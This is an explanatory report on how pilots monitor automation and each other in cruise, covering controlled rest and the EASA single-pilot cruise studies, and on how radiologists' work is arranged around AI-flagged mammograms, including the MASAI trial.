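Over land, a controller often notices quickly when an aircraft leaves its route. Over the ocean, the aircraft may be beyond the range of radar and ordinary voice radio, so the crew have to be more careful to catch their own navigation errors.

Before entering oceanic airspace, the pilots compare the route the controller cleared with the one in the flight management system, waypoint by waypoint. Each pilot should do this independently, because a pilot who has just typed a coordinate tends to see what they meant to type. Crews also compare their altimeters about once an hour. Where aircraft pass only 1,000 feet above or below each other, the two main altimeters should agree to within 200 feet.

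On North Atlantic routes, crews usually check the aircraft's position again about ten minutes after each waypoint by marking it on a chart that shows the cleared route. The route on the chart must come from the clearance, because one copied from the flight management system would repeat any mistake in that system.

Ten minutes is a useful interval because an error in the next waypoint is by then large enough to see on the chart but still far from its full size. Waypoints on these routes are often 10 degrees of longitude apart, or about 390 nautical miles at 50 degrees north. If the crew entered the next waypoint one degree of latitude too far north, the aircraft would be 60 nautical miles off its route when it got there. After ten minutes at 480 knots, it would have flown 80 nautical miles and be about 12 off its route (80 ÷ 390 × 60), with about 40 minutes left before it reached the wrong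 waypoint.

### Speaking up and taking over

The FAA recommends that when the aircraft deviates from its flightpath, the pilot monitoring first point out the deviation, then suggest a correction, and finally take the controls if neither works. The airline should decide in advance how large a deviation requires a callout, what words each pilot uses, and when the pilot monitoring should take over.

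The FAA lets each airline decide how large a deviation the monitoring pilot should call out. A set limit makes speaking up easier, particularly for a first officer monitoring a captain, because "ten knots low" is then a routine call and the captain has less reason to hear it as criticism.

The FAA's example of the sequence comes from a landing, but a similar problem can occur when an aircraft climbs from one cruising level to another. The FAA warns about using vertical speed mode for climbs at high altitude, where the engines have little thrust to spare. In this mode, the autopilot holds the rate of climb the pilot selected. If the engines cannot produce enough thrust for that rate, the autopilot raises the nose to maintain it, and the aircraft slows down.

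Suppose an aircraft is climbing from 35,000 to 37,000 feet in this mode with a target speed of 260 knots, and the airline requires a callout at 10 knots below target. At 250 knots the pilot monitoring says, "Speed, ten knots low." The pilot flying should answer, "Correcting," and select a lower rate of climb. The pilot monitoring keeps watching until the speed returns to 260 knots.

If the pilot flying says nothing and the speed keeps falling, the pilot monitoring tries again and adds a suggestion: "Speed, fifteen low. Reduce the climb rate." If there is still no reply or correction, the pilot monitoring says, "I have control," becomes the pilot flying, disconnects the autopilot, lowers the nose and lets the speed recover.

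Two unanswered challenges are a reason to take over because a pilot may be incapacitated without showing it. Someone who is short of oxygen or has had a small stroke can sit upright with a hand on the controls and not respond. The rule also covers a healthy pilot who is too absorbed in something else to hear. The pilot monitoring does not need to work out the cause before acting. They should not wait for a second unanswered challenge if the aircraft is about to stall. The FAA wants pilots to practise judging how much time they have.

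When one pilot takes control from the other, both may end up flying, with nobody monitoring. The FAA found accidents and incidents in which this happened. The pilot who takes over knows why, but the one who was flying may be startled and still trying to understand what happened, which makes it harder to switch at once to monitoring. Airlines should therefore have crews practise takeovers by first officers as well as by captains.

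The pilot flying may also have to intervene when the automation does not fly the aircraft as intended. If the aircraft is not keeping to its planned height profile, the pilot can often switch to a simpler mode and leave the autopilot on. In another of the FAA's examples, the crew expect a level turn to the right, but the aircraft rolls left, adds power and pitches up. The pilot flying should immediately disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle and fly manually. The crew can find out why the computer turned left after the aircraft is back on its path.

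### Distractions and badly timed tasks

US rules ban non-essential tasks and conversation during taxi, take-off and landing, and below 10,000 feet except in cruise. Above that height pilots may chat, which probably helps them stay awake. A separate rule still bars them from using a personal phone or laptop at the controls, except for limited purposes related to the flight, safety or their work.

The FAA adds that only one pilot should be looking down at any time while the aircraft is moving. A pilot who needs to read a chart or type a long message should say so, and the other keeps looking at the instruments. Afterwards, the pilot who was looking down should check the annunciator and the flight instruments before doing anything else. This has to be a habit, because most lapses in monitoring have no consequences, so pilots often don't notice them.

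A procedure can itself distract pilots from monitoring. The FAA describes an airline that required one pilot to make a passenger announcement when the aircraft climbed or descended through 10,000 feet. At that height, controllers are likely to issue a new altitude or radio frequency. While one pilot spoke to the cabin, the other handled these changes alone, with nobody checking them. The airline noticed this in a review of its procedures and dropped the announcement.

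Each pilot was following the rules, so more attention would not have solved the problem. The FAA teaches that every flight has moments when the risk of deviation is higher, and that crews can predict them. In cruise, these include a change of level or a new route. Pilots should do paperwork before or after these moments, and airlines should not require unrelated tasks during them.

### Controlled rest

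Pilots on a night flight may become too sleepy to monitor properly, even if they slept well beforehand. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule *CAT.OP.MPA.210 Crew members at stations* requires pilots on duty to stay alert and to take countermeasures if they cannot. One countermeasure in Europe, Canada, Australia and several other places is controlled rest, in which one pilot takes a short nap in the cockpit seat while the other flies.

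Controlled rest differs from the planned rest on very long flights, where three or four pilots take turns to sleep for several hours away from the controls while two others fly. During controlled rest there may be only two pilots on board, in which case the one who stays awake has nobody to point out a mistake.

The argument for letting one pilot nap during cruise is that pilots may otherwise fall asleep unintentionally. The Fatigue Countermeasures Working Group's *Controlled Rest on the Flight Deck* (2018), a guide by airline staff, pilots' unions and researchers, describes a 1994 study that measured pilots' brain activity in the cockpit. Some pilots had a 40-minute opportunity to nap, and others did not. Four of the nine pilots without one fell asleep anyway during cruise, on five occasions and sometimes for more than ten minutes. Pilots without a nap were also twice as likely to have brief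 episodes of sleep in critical phases, including descent and landing. Nine pilots are too few to give a reliable rate, but the study shows that forbidding naps doesn't keep everyone awake. When a nap is planned, the other pilot at least knows about it and can prepare.

The FAA has not accepted this argument. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA lets airline pilots nap in flight only if there are enough of them to keep two on the flight deck, although the US Coast Guard and Air Force permit controlled rest. Regulators in Japan and Brazil also did not endorse controlled rest when the working group wrote its guide.

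Where the rules allow controlled rest, the crew follow a set order. They choose a quiet part of the cruise, and the pilot who will rest briefs the other on any duties to take over, then fastens the harness and moves the seat to avoid knocking the controls. OPSGROUP's *The Dos and Don'ts of Controlled Rest*, an informal account by a pilot, adds that the crew agree a time with the cabin staff. If the cabin staff have heard nothing by then, they check that the other pilot hasn't fallen asleep too.

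The rest lasts at most 45 minutes. The UK CAA's *GM1 NCC.GEN.106(d) Pilot-in-command responsibilities and authority*, guidance for non-commercial operators, explains that this limits sleep to about 30 minutes. Longer naps can lead to deep sleep, which leaves people slow and confused for a while after waking, a condition known as sleep inertia. Until the resting pilot is back on duty, the other should avoid any system change that a second person would normally have to check.

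After waking, the pilot has 20 minutes to recover and should not have sole control of the aircraft during that time. The Fatigue Countermeasures Working Group treats 20 minutes as a minimum and would also keep the pilot out of flight duties and briefings. It notes that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation agency, left the recovery period out of its recommended procedure. Practice may be looser than the guidance, since the pilot writing for OPSGROUP allows only about 15 minutes.

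Even a 20-minute recovery after a nap may be too short for some people. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study of one-pilot cruise for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), cite earlier research in which sleep inertia lasted up to 35 minutes. But a longer recovery would extend the time the other pilot spends without a fully alert colleague. The present limits already allow a total of 65 minutes of this, well beyond the point at which most laboratory observers begin to miss more signals.

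The returning pilot then gets a briefing. Rutten and colleagues note that EU guidance calls for an appropriate briefing but doesn't specify its contents, so each airline has to decide what to include. The FAA's list of briefing items for a pilot returning from any break would be a reasonable start.

Airlines may not use controlled rest to lengthen working days. In its position paper *Controlled Rest on the Flight Deck*, IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, accepts it only for unexpected tiredness and says that crews cannot plan it before the flight. EASA's *FAQ n.47640* does not count it toward the rest the law requires between or during duties. EASA also expects airlines to track how often crews use it. If pilots called in from standby regularly need a nap, they have probably been awake too long before the flight, and the airline should change its standby arrangements.

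## How cruise monitoring fails, and whether one pilot could do it

On 21 October 2009, Northwest Airlines Flight 188, an Airbus A320 from San Diego, flew past its destination, Minneapolis, at cruising height. Controllers had been unable to reach the crew for more than an hour. The two pilots had their laptops out and were discussing the airline's new scheduling system. They realised their mistake when a flight attendant called to ask when they would land, and the aircraft was more than 100 miles past the city before it turned back. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the incident to the crew's failure to monitor the radio, the instruments and the progress of the flight.

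A monitor has to look, notice, judge and act, and this crew failed to look. The displays showed the aircraft's position correctly throughout, and once the pilots looked, they understood at once and flew back. Having a second pilot did not help because the same conversation absorbed both of them, so their lapses were not independent. The lapses ended only when someone in the cabin intervened.

When ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, the pilots remarked within seconds that they had lost their speed readings. But according to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, neither pilot identified the stall that followed, although the stall warning at one point sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

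The attempts to intervene failed as well. The pilot monitoring told his colleague several times to descend, which was the right correction, but he took the controls only about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The other pilot took them back almost immediately without saying so. The captain, who had gone to rest a few minutes before the trouble started, returned at about the time of this exchange. The aircraft was already falling, and he could not work out what had happened while he was away.

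So having a second or even a third pilot does not guarantee that errors will be caught. But investigators write reports about flights on which the crew missed something. When one pilot catches the other's wrong entry, usually nobody outside the cockpit hears of it, so accident reports cannot show how much the second pilot contributes.

### Why "stay vigilant" is poor advice

In *Vigilance impossible* (2015), Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler observed airline pilots doing routine monitoring in a simulated cockpit and asked them about their thoughts as they worked. Unlike observers in laboratory studies of the vigilance decrement, the pilots did not get worse at monitoring as uneventful time passed. They missed things for two other reasons.

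Pilots missed things they should have caught for two reasons. The first was that other tasks kept coming up, and pilots turned to them. The second was mind wandering, which pilots reported a great deal of when nothing interrupted them. They mostly let their minds wander when it would do no obvious harm, but if no such moment came, their minds wandered anyway and they missed things.

Telling pilots to concentrate harder addresses neither problem. Interruptions distract even motivated pilots, and Casner and Schooler suspect that the urge to let the mind wander may be irresistible. Their results favour checks tied to an event, such as the fuel check at each waypoint, because a pilot whose mind wanders between waypoints can still do the check. The results also support the FAA's advice on when to do other tasks.

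Both problems should be worse for a pilot who is alone. That pilot has to handle every radio call, cabin call and message while nobody else watches the instruments, and has nobody to talk to during the quiet stretches.

### The proposal to leave one pilot at the controls

Extended minimum crew operations (eMCO) would leave one pilot alone at the controls for part of the cruise while the other sleeps. The aim is to reduce the number of pilots on the longest flights, which now carry three or four.

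Aircraft manufacturers proposed to EASA that one pilot fly alone for part of the cruise. EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR, to find out whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots throughout. Rutten and colleagues compiled the results in mid-2025. They expected each solo segment to last 120 to 150 minutes, about three times the limit for a controlled rest.

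A segment could start only if the autopilot was engaged, there was no significant failure, and no trouble with weather or airspace was foreseeable. The pilots would first brief each other on the state of the aircraft, the route ahead and what to do if something went wrong. If any of those conditions no longer held, or the work became too much for one person, the pilot flying would abort the segment and wake the other.

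The lone pilot would therefore handle only the routine part of the flight, and two pilots would deal with anything difficult. For that to work, the lone pilot has to notice the difficulty and call for help early enough, and the sleeping pilot has to be able to help soon after waking. The researchers tested parts of this in two simulator studies.

### Waking up to an engine fire

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes the study of sleep, fatigue and boredom, which took place in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig. The researchers wanted ten crews to fly twice, once with an interrupted solo segment and once without. In ten months they found five crews, and each flew once. The study paid only the pilots' expenses, and the researchers thought the subject's political sensitivity might also have discouraged pilots from taking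 part.

The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours of sleep. At 6 a.m. they began a simulated flight from Munich to Cape Verde, and half an hour later the first officer went to sleep in his seat while the captain flew alone. This segment ran its full 150 minutes for two crews, whose first officers were woken 20 minutes before the end. For the other three crews, a controller announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed. The captain had to wake the first officer, and three minutes later an engine caught fire. The two uninterrupted crews faced the same closure and fire about 40 minutes after their segment ended.

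First officers in the full segments slept for an average of 99 minutes. Two of the three in the interrupted segments had usable sleep recordings. They had slept for 38 minutes on average and had been awake for about four when the fire began. The crews took these average times, in minutes, to deal with it:

| Action after the fire warning | First officer awake for about an hour | First officer just woken |
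|---|---|---|
| Fire button pushed | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 | 6.1 |

The urgent actions took about the same time in both groups. Most of the difference in the last row comes from one crew that needed 11 minutes, and Fischer and colleagues do not regard clearing the warning as urgent.

These times are weak evidence of whether the woken pilot was useful. One of the three first officers judged himself unfit to act, so waking him didn't help. His captain did both jobs and cross-checked his own work as best he could, and the fire went out. The test was also fairly easy. The recordings showed that both men woke from light sleep, and they woke in the morning rather than the middle of the night.

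The captains' reports from the solo segments are more worrying. Four of the five rated their fatigue as high, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Both captains who flew the full segment rated their boredom at six on a seven-point scale. One captain whose segment was interrupted said he would soon have ended it himself because he expected to become critically tired. Another pilot thought that in an emergency, the pilot who had been flying alone might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken.

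The experiment itself caused some of this tiredness. The pilots were badly short of sleep and could not use coffee or food to stay awake as they normally would. No crew flew the same morning schedule with both pilots awake, so the study cannot separate the effect of being alone from the effect of a 3 a.m. start.

The sleeping colleague also changed how the captains behaved. They moved about less, and some called the cabin or the controllers less often than they would have liked, for fear of waking him. Pilots do these things to stay alert. The captains also hesitated to abort the segment, even though they quickly recognised that an airport closure was one of the agreed reasons to abort.

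Crews in the interrupted flights said that working together again was difficult and took longer than usual. The first officer had only just woken and had missed more than an hour of the flight. One captain slowed down after the airport closure to give his colleague time to wake up fully, and later wondered whether eMCO might lead pilots into unsafe decisions of this kind. Rutten and colleagues note that the experiment gave crews no set briefing for an aborted segment, so better procedures might help.

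### Deciding alone

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports the other study, which looked at workload and decisions. In September 2024, nine crews each flew two scenarios in an A350 simulator in Munich. The captain always took the rest break while the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone.

The captains waited in a briefing room or at the coffee bar instead of sleeping, and were back in their seats within a few minutes of a call. For 15 minutes after the call, they were supposed to watch and catch up without touching anything or taking part in decisions. This stood in for the time a real sleeper would need to recover, so the study shows the effects of separating the crew but not the effects of grogginess.

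In the medical scenario, on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, the cabin crew called after ten minutes to report that a passenger felt dizzy. Ten minutes later he was unconscious. Ten minutes after that he had come round and a doctor called him stable, but five minutes later the doctor wanted to land as quickly as possible. Meanwhile, strong crosswinds closed Lisbon, the obvious diversion airport.

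The pilots had no rule for when to wake the captain. Four of the nine did so after the first or second call, because they expected the work to build up. The other five waited for the last call, when a diversion was unavoidable. In the debriefing, pilots said that the more experienced they were, the longer they would wait. First officers also worried about waking a captain unnecessarily.

That worry matters because eMCO depends on the lone pilot asking for help. If most calls are unnecessary and each one interrupts a colleague's sleep, pilots will learn to wait for stronger evidence, much as mammogram readers do when cancer is rare. Pilots would be even more reluctant to call if the flight could legally reach its destination only when both pilots had completed their planned rest.

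The failure scenario left no such doubt. Ten minutes into the solo segment of a flight from Munich to San Francisco, one of the aircraft's hydraulic systems overheated and set off a caution that the crew's checklist gave as a reason to abort. Each of the nine pilots woke the captain within about three minutes. As the captain sat down, another hydraulic system began to lose fluid, which left the aircraft dependent on an electrical backup.

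All nine lone pilots switched off the correct pumps, and several read the checklist aloud to themselves as they worked. One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure. He noticed only because this set off another warning, and he blamed the mistake on his workload.

The lone pilots' ratings of mental demand varied widely. On a scale from zero to ten, the median was 3.0 in the medical scenario and 7.9 in the hydraulic one, where two pilots gave the maximum and two gave zero. Once the captain was fully back on duty, the median fell only slightly in the hydraulic scenario, to 6.8, and rose to 4.0 in the medical one. These figures probably understate the strain of being alone, because five of the nine captains in the medical scenario and six in the hydraulic one started helping before their 15 minutes were up.

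Pilots called the waiting period artificial, particularly for a captain, who is responsible for the flight. Some wanted the returning pilot to decide when he was ready. Rutten and colleagues warn that people judge their own sleep inertia poorly and may overestimate what they can do. A fixed wait is safer in theory, but pilots are least likely to follow it in an emergency.

In the hydraulic scenario, the returning captains rated their own awareness higher than the pilots who had been flying rated theirs, with medians of 46.9 and 32.8 on a scale from 4 to 70. The captains credited the A350's status pages, which list each failure and its consequences. Several pilots said an older or less automated Airbus would have been much harder to manage. The captains' ratings may be too high, because a captain who doesn't know what he has missed has no reason to rate himself low. The captains had also been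 drinking coffee rather than sleeping, so a captain who had just woken might be less aware.

### What the returning captain changed

The choice of diversion airport gives the clearest evidence of what a second pilot adds. On eight of the 18 flights, the pilot flying chose an airport before the captain was back on duty. Crews changed four of those choices after the captain joined in.

One of them was a plain mistake. In the medical scenario, a pilot headed for Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. He found out only when he went through his decision with the captain, and they flew to Faro instead. They lost a few minutes in the simulator, and would have lost more if they had found out on the approach.

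The other changes are harder to count in the captain's favour. Two, both in the hydraulic scenario, sent the aircraft to London, about an hour further away, although the cockpit display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. Three crews had calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust, which was still available, and so ruled out every nearer runway. Niedermeier and Buch could not establish whether the crews left it out on purpose. If it was an oversight, both pilots in each crew missed it. In the medical scenario, one returning captain proposed Lisbon because he had missed the notice about the airport.

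The study had no comparison group of crews who stayed together throughout, so it cannot be used to work out how many bad choices the captain's absence caused. It does show that a second pilot helps by being someone the first has to explain decisions to. The pilot who chose Lisbon had all the information he needed, and he found his own error when he had to explain his choice to someone else.

### What would have to replace the second pilot

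If a lone pilot falls ill, someone or something has to notice. In a 1971 simulation cited by Rutten and colleagues, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to recognise that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues argue that whatever replaces the second pilot has to do about as well.

No proposed method yet reliably detects when a pilot is incapacitated. Cameras can measure how often a pilot's eyes close, but lighting and sunglasses may interfere, and closed eyes are only one sign of trouble. Software could look for illogical inputs, but in cruise a pilot may have no reason to touch anything for a long time. A button that the pilot must press at intervals, like those in trains, would detect a collapse but could also interrupt other work or raise false alarms.

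Cabin crew could check on a lone pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment, seven and a half minutes would pass on average before anyone noticed, five times as long as with a colleague in the next seat. Cabin crew might also miss that a pilot was confused if the pilot was still talking, and some cargo flights carry no cabin crew.

Cross-checking is even harder to replace. A computer could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no technical or procedural substitute for the rest, so a lone pilot would have to check his own work on those.

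Having one pilot asleep creates two more problems. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and in that time the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask. The pilot flying also cannot leave the seat during a segment of up to two and a half hours, although healthy pilots use the toilet slightly more often than that on average. If the pilot flying cannot wait, the resting pilot has to take over while still groggy. Pilots in the A320 study thought this might be a bigger obstacle than fatigue.

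The manufacturers told the researchers that their aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot, but gave no details of these or of the systems that would support the briefings. The researchers therefore could not estimate how well either kind of system would work.

### Not demonstrated, and not shown to be unsafe

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This conclusion is about the evidence for eMCO, and doesn't mean that they measured the risk of flying with one pilot and found it too high.

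The simulator studies could not have settled whether eMCO is as safe as normal flying. If the true failure rate were 28%, all nine A350 crews would still handle an emergency perfectly about one time in 20 (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05), and no airline could accept a rate anywhere near that. For the three crews in the interrupted A320 flights, the corresponding rate is 63%. The handful of mistakes in the studies also cannot show that eMCO is more dangerous than normal flying, because no normal crew flew the same scenarios.

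Those who want eMCO have to show that it is as safe as current operations. Nobody has, so a regulator can refuse it without showing that it is dangerous. That seems right when the current system already works well. The regulator's decision could change, for example if a manufacturer submitted a monitoring system that recognises an impaired pilot within about 90 seconds and tested it on enough people to know how often it fails.

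More data alone would not be enough, because the researchers found no adequate replacement for at least two of the second pilot's tasks, cross-checking decisions and recognising a colleague in trouble. As the manufacturers have described it so far, eMCO would remove both for up to two and a half hours at a time.

### The manufacturers and the pilots

The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already so automated that one pilot can manage long stretches of cruise, and that new systems, procedures and training can make up for the absence of the second pilot. Supporters also say that eMCO would give pilots more chances to sleep. They can point out that one pilot already flies alone while the other takes a controlled rest or goes to the toilet. A planned single-pilot segment, in an aircraft built for it and with a proper briefing beforehand, might have better safeguards than some of these periods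 do now.

Rutten and colleagues accepted that pilots would have more opportunity to sleep, but could not tell whether they would end up less tired. They also doubted the savings. Airlines would have to pay for new systems and training, and would benefit mainly if regulators let two pilots work longer duties than they allow now. The researchers found no sign of such a plan.

Pilots made their case against eMCO in *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper that their international federation (IFALPA) and those of transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) submitted to the International Civil Aviation Organization's assembly in August 2025. The federations argue that eMCO removes a layer of checking, tires the pilot who stays awake and does not solve the problem of pilot incapacitation. They add that new pilots learn by flying beside experienced ones, a point that pilots in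 the A320 study also raised. They believe the motive is economic and that eMCO solves no existing safety problem.

The European study supports much of this, but the federations go further. They quote its conclusion accurately, then claim to agree with the researchers that the risks are "beyond tolerable levels", which the researchers never said. They also predict that eMCO would raise airlines' costs, but give no figures. Their argument about cross-checking is sound, though, because the Lisbon mistake happened just as they describe.

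Simons and Maher (2025) argue that data from today's long-haul flights with extra pilots cannot predict how monotony, in-flight sleep and sleep inertia would affect alertness under eMCO. Its supporters will therefore need new trials.

The dispute affected the research. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) records that Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and the pilots' associations joined the group that advised the project. Airbus is listed as attending only the last of three workshops, held in January 2025 after the simulator flights were over, though members could also contribute through interviews. Because the subject was sensitive, EASA kept the project out of public conferences and asked the researchers to stop updating its website. The researchers had planned a public final event for at least 50 people, but it became a restricted online meeting with 28.

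The study was meant to inform RMT.0739, EASA's rulemaking task for eMCO. When the study ended in June 2025, EU rules still required two pilots on any jet airliner, and the researchers had not found the evidence of equal safety needed to change them. DLR planned further experiments on sleep inertia, including ways to help a pilot recover from it faster.

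## How radiologists' work is arranged around AI-flagged images

Radiologists rarely have to take over from a machine within seconds, as a pilot may. Their difficulty lies more in what the software shows them, whether they see it before or after forming their own opinion, and whether anyone looks at the images it passes over. "Reviewing flagged images" can mean any of five jobs, and the answers differ for each:

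| What the software does | What the radiologist sees | What happens to images it does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Moves urgent scans up the list | A reordered list or an alert | The radiologist reads them later |
| Marks suspicious spots | Marks on the image | The radiologist reads them without marks |
| Scores risk to decide how many people read | A score, often with marks | One radiologist reads them instead of two |
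| Offers a second look | An alert after calling an image normal | The radiologist's first decision stands |
| Reports normal images by itself | Only the remaining images | Nobody reads them |

### Moving urgent scans up the list

A bleed in the brain may need treatment within the hour, but the scan that shows it can be queued behind a dozen routine ones. Triage software analyses scans as they arrive and moves those that look urgent up the radiologist's worklist, or sends an alert. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it under 21 CFR 892.2080 and describes it as software that prioritises images but gives no other information from its analysis. The radiologist learns that a scan may be urgent, then reads all of it in the usual way.

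Suppose each scan takes six minutes to read and a scan showing a bleed is 15th in line. Without software, the radiologist reaches it after 84 minutes. If the software flags it, the radiologist reads it next. If the software misses it and moves five other scans ahead of it, it waits 114 minutes. A radiologist still reads it, so the miss delays the diagnosis but should not prevent it. The rule for this software, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, reflects this by requiring manufacturers to test how well the triage works, for example whether clinicians get to the prioritised images sooner, as well as how accurate the algorithm is.

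Triage software also exists for screening mammograms. Innolitics, a company that republishes FDA device records, lists a product that flags suspicious mammograms within the normal worklist. In testing, its sensitivity was 84.4%, so it left roughly one cancer in six unflagged. This is acceptable if radiologists read unflagged images as carefully as flagged ones, but becomes dangerous if they start to treat unflagged images as probably normal, a use the FDA category does not provide for.

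### Marking suspicious spots

A second kind of software draws the radiologist's attention to particular places in the image. Under the US rule, 21 CFR 892.2070, it is not meant to replace a qualified radiologist's review, to triage, or to recommend a diagnosis, according to the text in *Medical image analyzer* in AGORA, an online archive of AI law. One such program, qXR-Detect, highlights suspicious regions on chest X-rays and sorts them into six categories, such as lung and bone. Its users must not treat the output as the primary interpretation, according to the FDA record that Innolitics republishes.

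A third rule, 21 CFR 892.2090, covers software that helps with both detection and diagnosis, which can mark a spot and indicate how suspicious it is. The FDA cleared MammoScreen 2.0, a mammogram program of this kind, in November 2021. Here too the radiologist makes the diagnosis. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US regulation, notes that most of the computer-aided detection and diagnosis devices the FDA has authorised are meant to support decisions, not to serve as the primary diagnostic tool.

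Under both rules, the radiologist reads every image in full, whether or not the software has marked it. A radiologist who sees the marks from the start may go straight to them and search the rest of the image less thoroughly. If the marks appear only after a complete reading, the radiologist has already searched the places where the software found nothing and has an opinion to compare with the marks. Reading the image first takes longer, and a hospital that bought the software to save time may be tempted to skip that step.

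### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists assess each screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But double reading takes twice as many readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. More than 99% of the women screened have no cancer, so nearly all second readings only confirm that an image is normal. If software can sort the images by risk, a screening programme could use a second radiologist only for those most likely to show cancer.

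The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in southwest Sweden compared AI-supported screening with standard double reading without AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two. Sixteen radiologists at one unit in Malmö read the images for both groups. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

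In the AI group, each mammogram went through these steps:

1. An AI program called Transpara gave it a risk score from 1 to 10. The developers had calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms got each score.
2. Mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 went to a worklist for single reading, and those with a score of 10 went to a list for double reading. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read from the single list.
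3. The radiologist, who could see the score, read the images without any marks.
4. If the score was 8, 9 or 10, the radiologist then switched on the software's marks, which circled suspicious areas and rated each from 1 to 98, and looked again.
5. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her for more tests, or referred the case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

When the software failed to produce a score, which happened for 0.7% of the mammograms, two radiologists read the images as usual. In both groups, the second radiologist in a double reading could see the first one's assessment. This is normal practice in the region, but it means the two readings were not independent.

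Lång and colleagues limited marks to the three highest scores because marks can distract readers and lead them to call healthy women back for more tests. They write that an earlier generation of marking software raised false positives and costs so much that its use in screening could not be justified.

Results from the first 80,000 women show how well the score sorted the mammograms:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Marks | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
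|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A radiologist working through the double-reading list therefore expects a cancer every 14 cases, while one reading the lowest scores may not see one for months. People call fewer cases abnormal when they expect few, as the missed mammograms in the hospital experiment showed. MASAI's designers used this effect by letting readers see the scores. They wanted readers to be more reluctant to recall women at low risk, which would reduce false alarms, and more willing to recall women at high risk, which would reduce misses. Other designers hide the score until after the reading to limit automation bias.

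The drawback is that there are few safeguards against missing a cancer with a score of 3. Only one radiologist reads the images, with no marks on them and a score that suggests there is nothing to find. The arrangement therefore depends on the software giving few cancers a low score. In earlier studies of the same version, 87 to 90% of cancers detected by screening and 45% of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds) had a score of 10.

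### Who decided on recall

The radiologists made every recall decision and often disagreed with the software. The software gave 7.2% of the mammograms a score of 10, but the radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the women. It also labelled about 1% as extra high risk. The researchers told the radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

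Among the first 80,000 women, readers recalled 189 of the 490 with this label, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have meant tests for another 301 women, some of whom may also have had cancer. Hernström and colleagues take the low recall rate as a sign of how important the radiologist's final decision is. The rate shows that readers were not simply following the label, but only later diagnoses can show whether they were right not to recall the others.

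### What the trial found

Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44.2%. These totals include readings at consensus meetings, which were about equally common in both groups. The trial did not measure how long the readings took. The time saved may be less than 44%, because only mammograms with lower scores went without a second reading, and radiologists usually read unremarkable images quickly.

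With fewer readings, the AI group still had more cancers detected:

| | AI-supported | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The last three rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026). The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. A programme that finds more cancers without reducing interval cancers may be finding mostly harmless ones.

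The researchers designed the trial to show that the new arrangement was non-inferior, meaning no worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. They set the margin at 20% more interval cancers by weighing extra interval cancers against the readings saved. At the control group's rate, that would be about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened.

The trial would pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two interval cancer rates was below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial passed narrowly. The interval is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

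A non-inferior result therefore does not show whether AI reduced interval cancers at all. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, a news report on the trial, says that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The observed rate was 12% lower, but the difference could easily be chance. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48), but these counts need the same caution, as Gommers and colleagues present them only as description.

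The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group, for a sensitivity of 338 ÷ 420 = 80.5%, and about 93 in the control group, for a sensitivity of 262 ÷ 355 = 73.8%.

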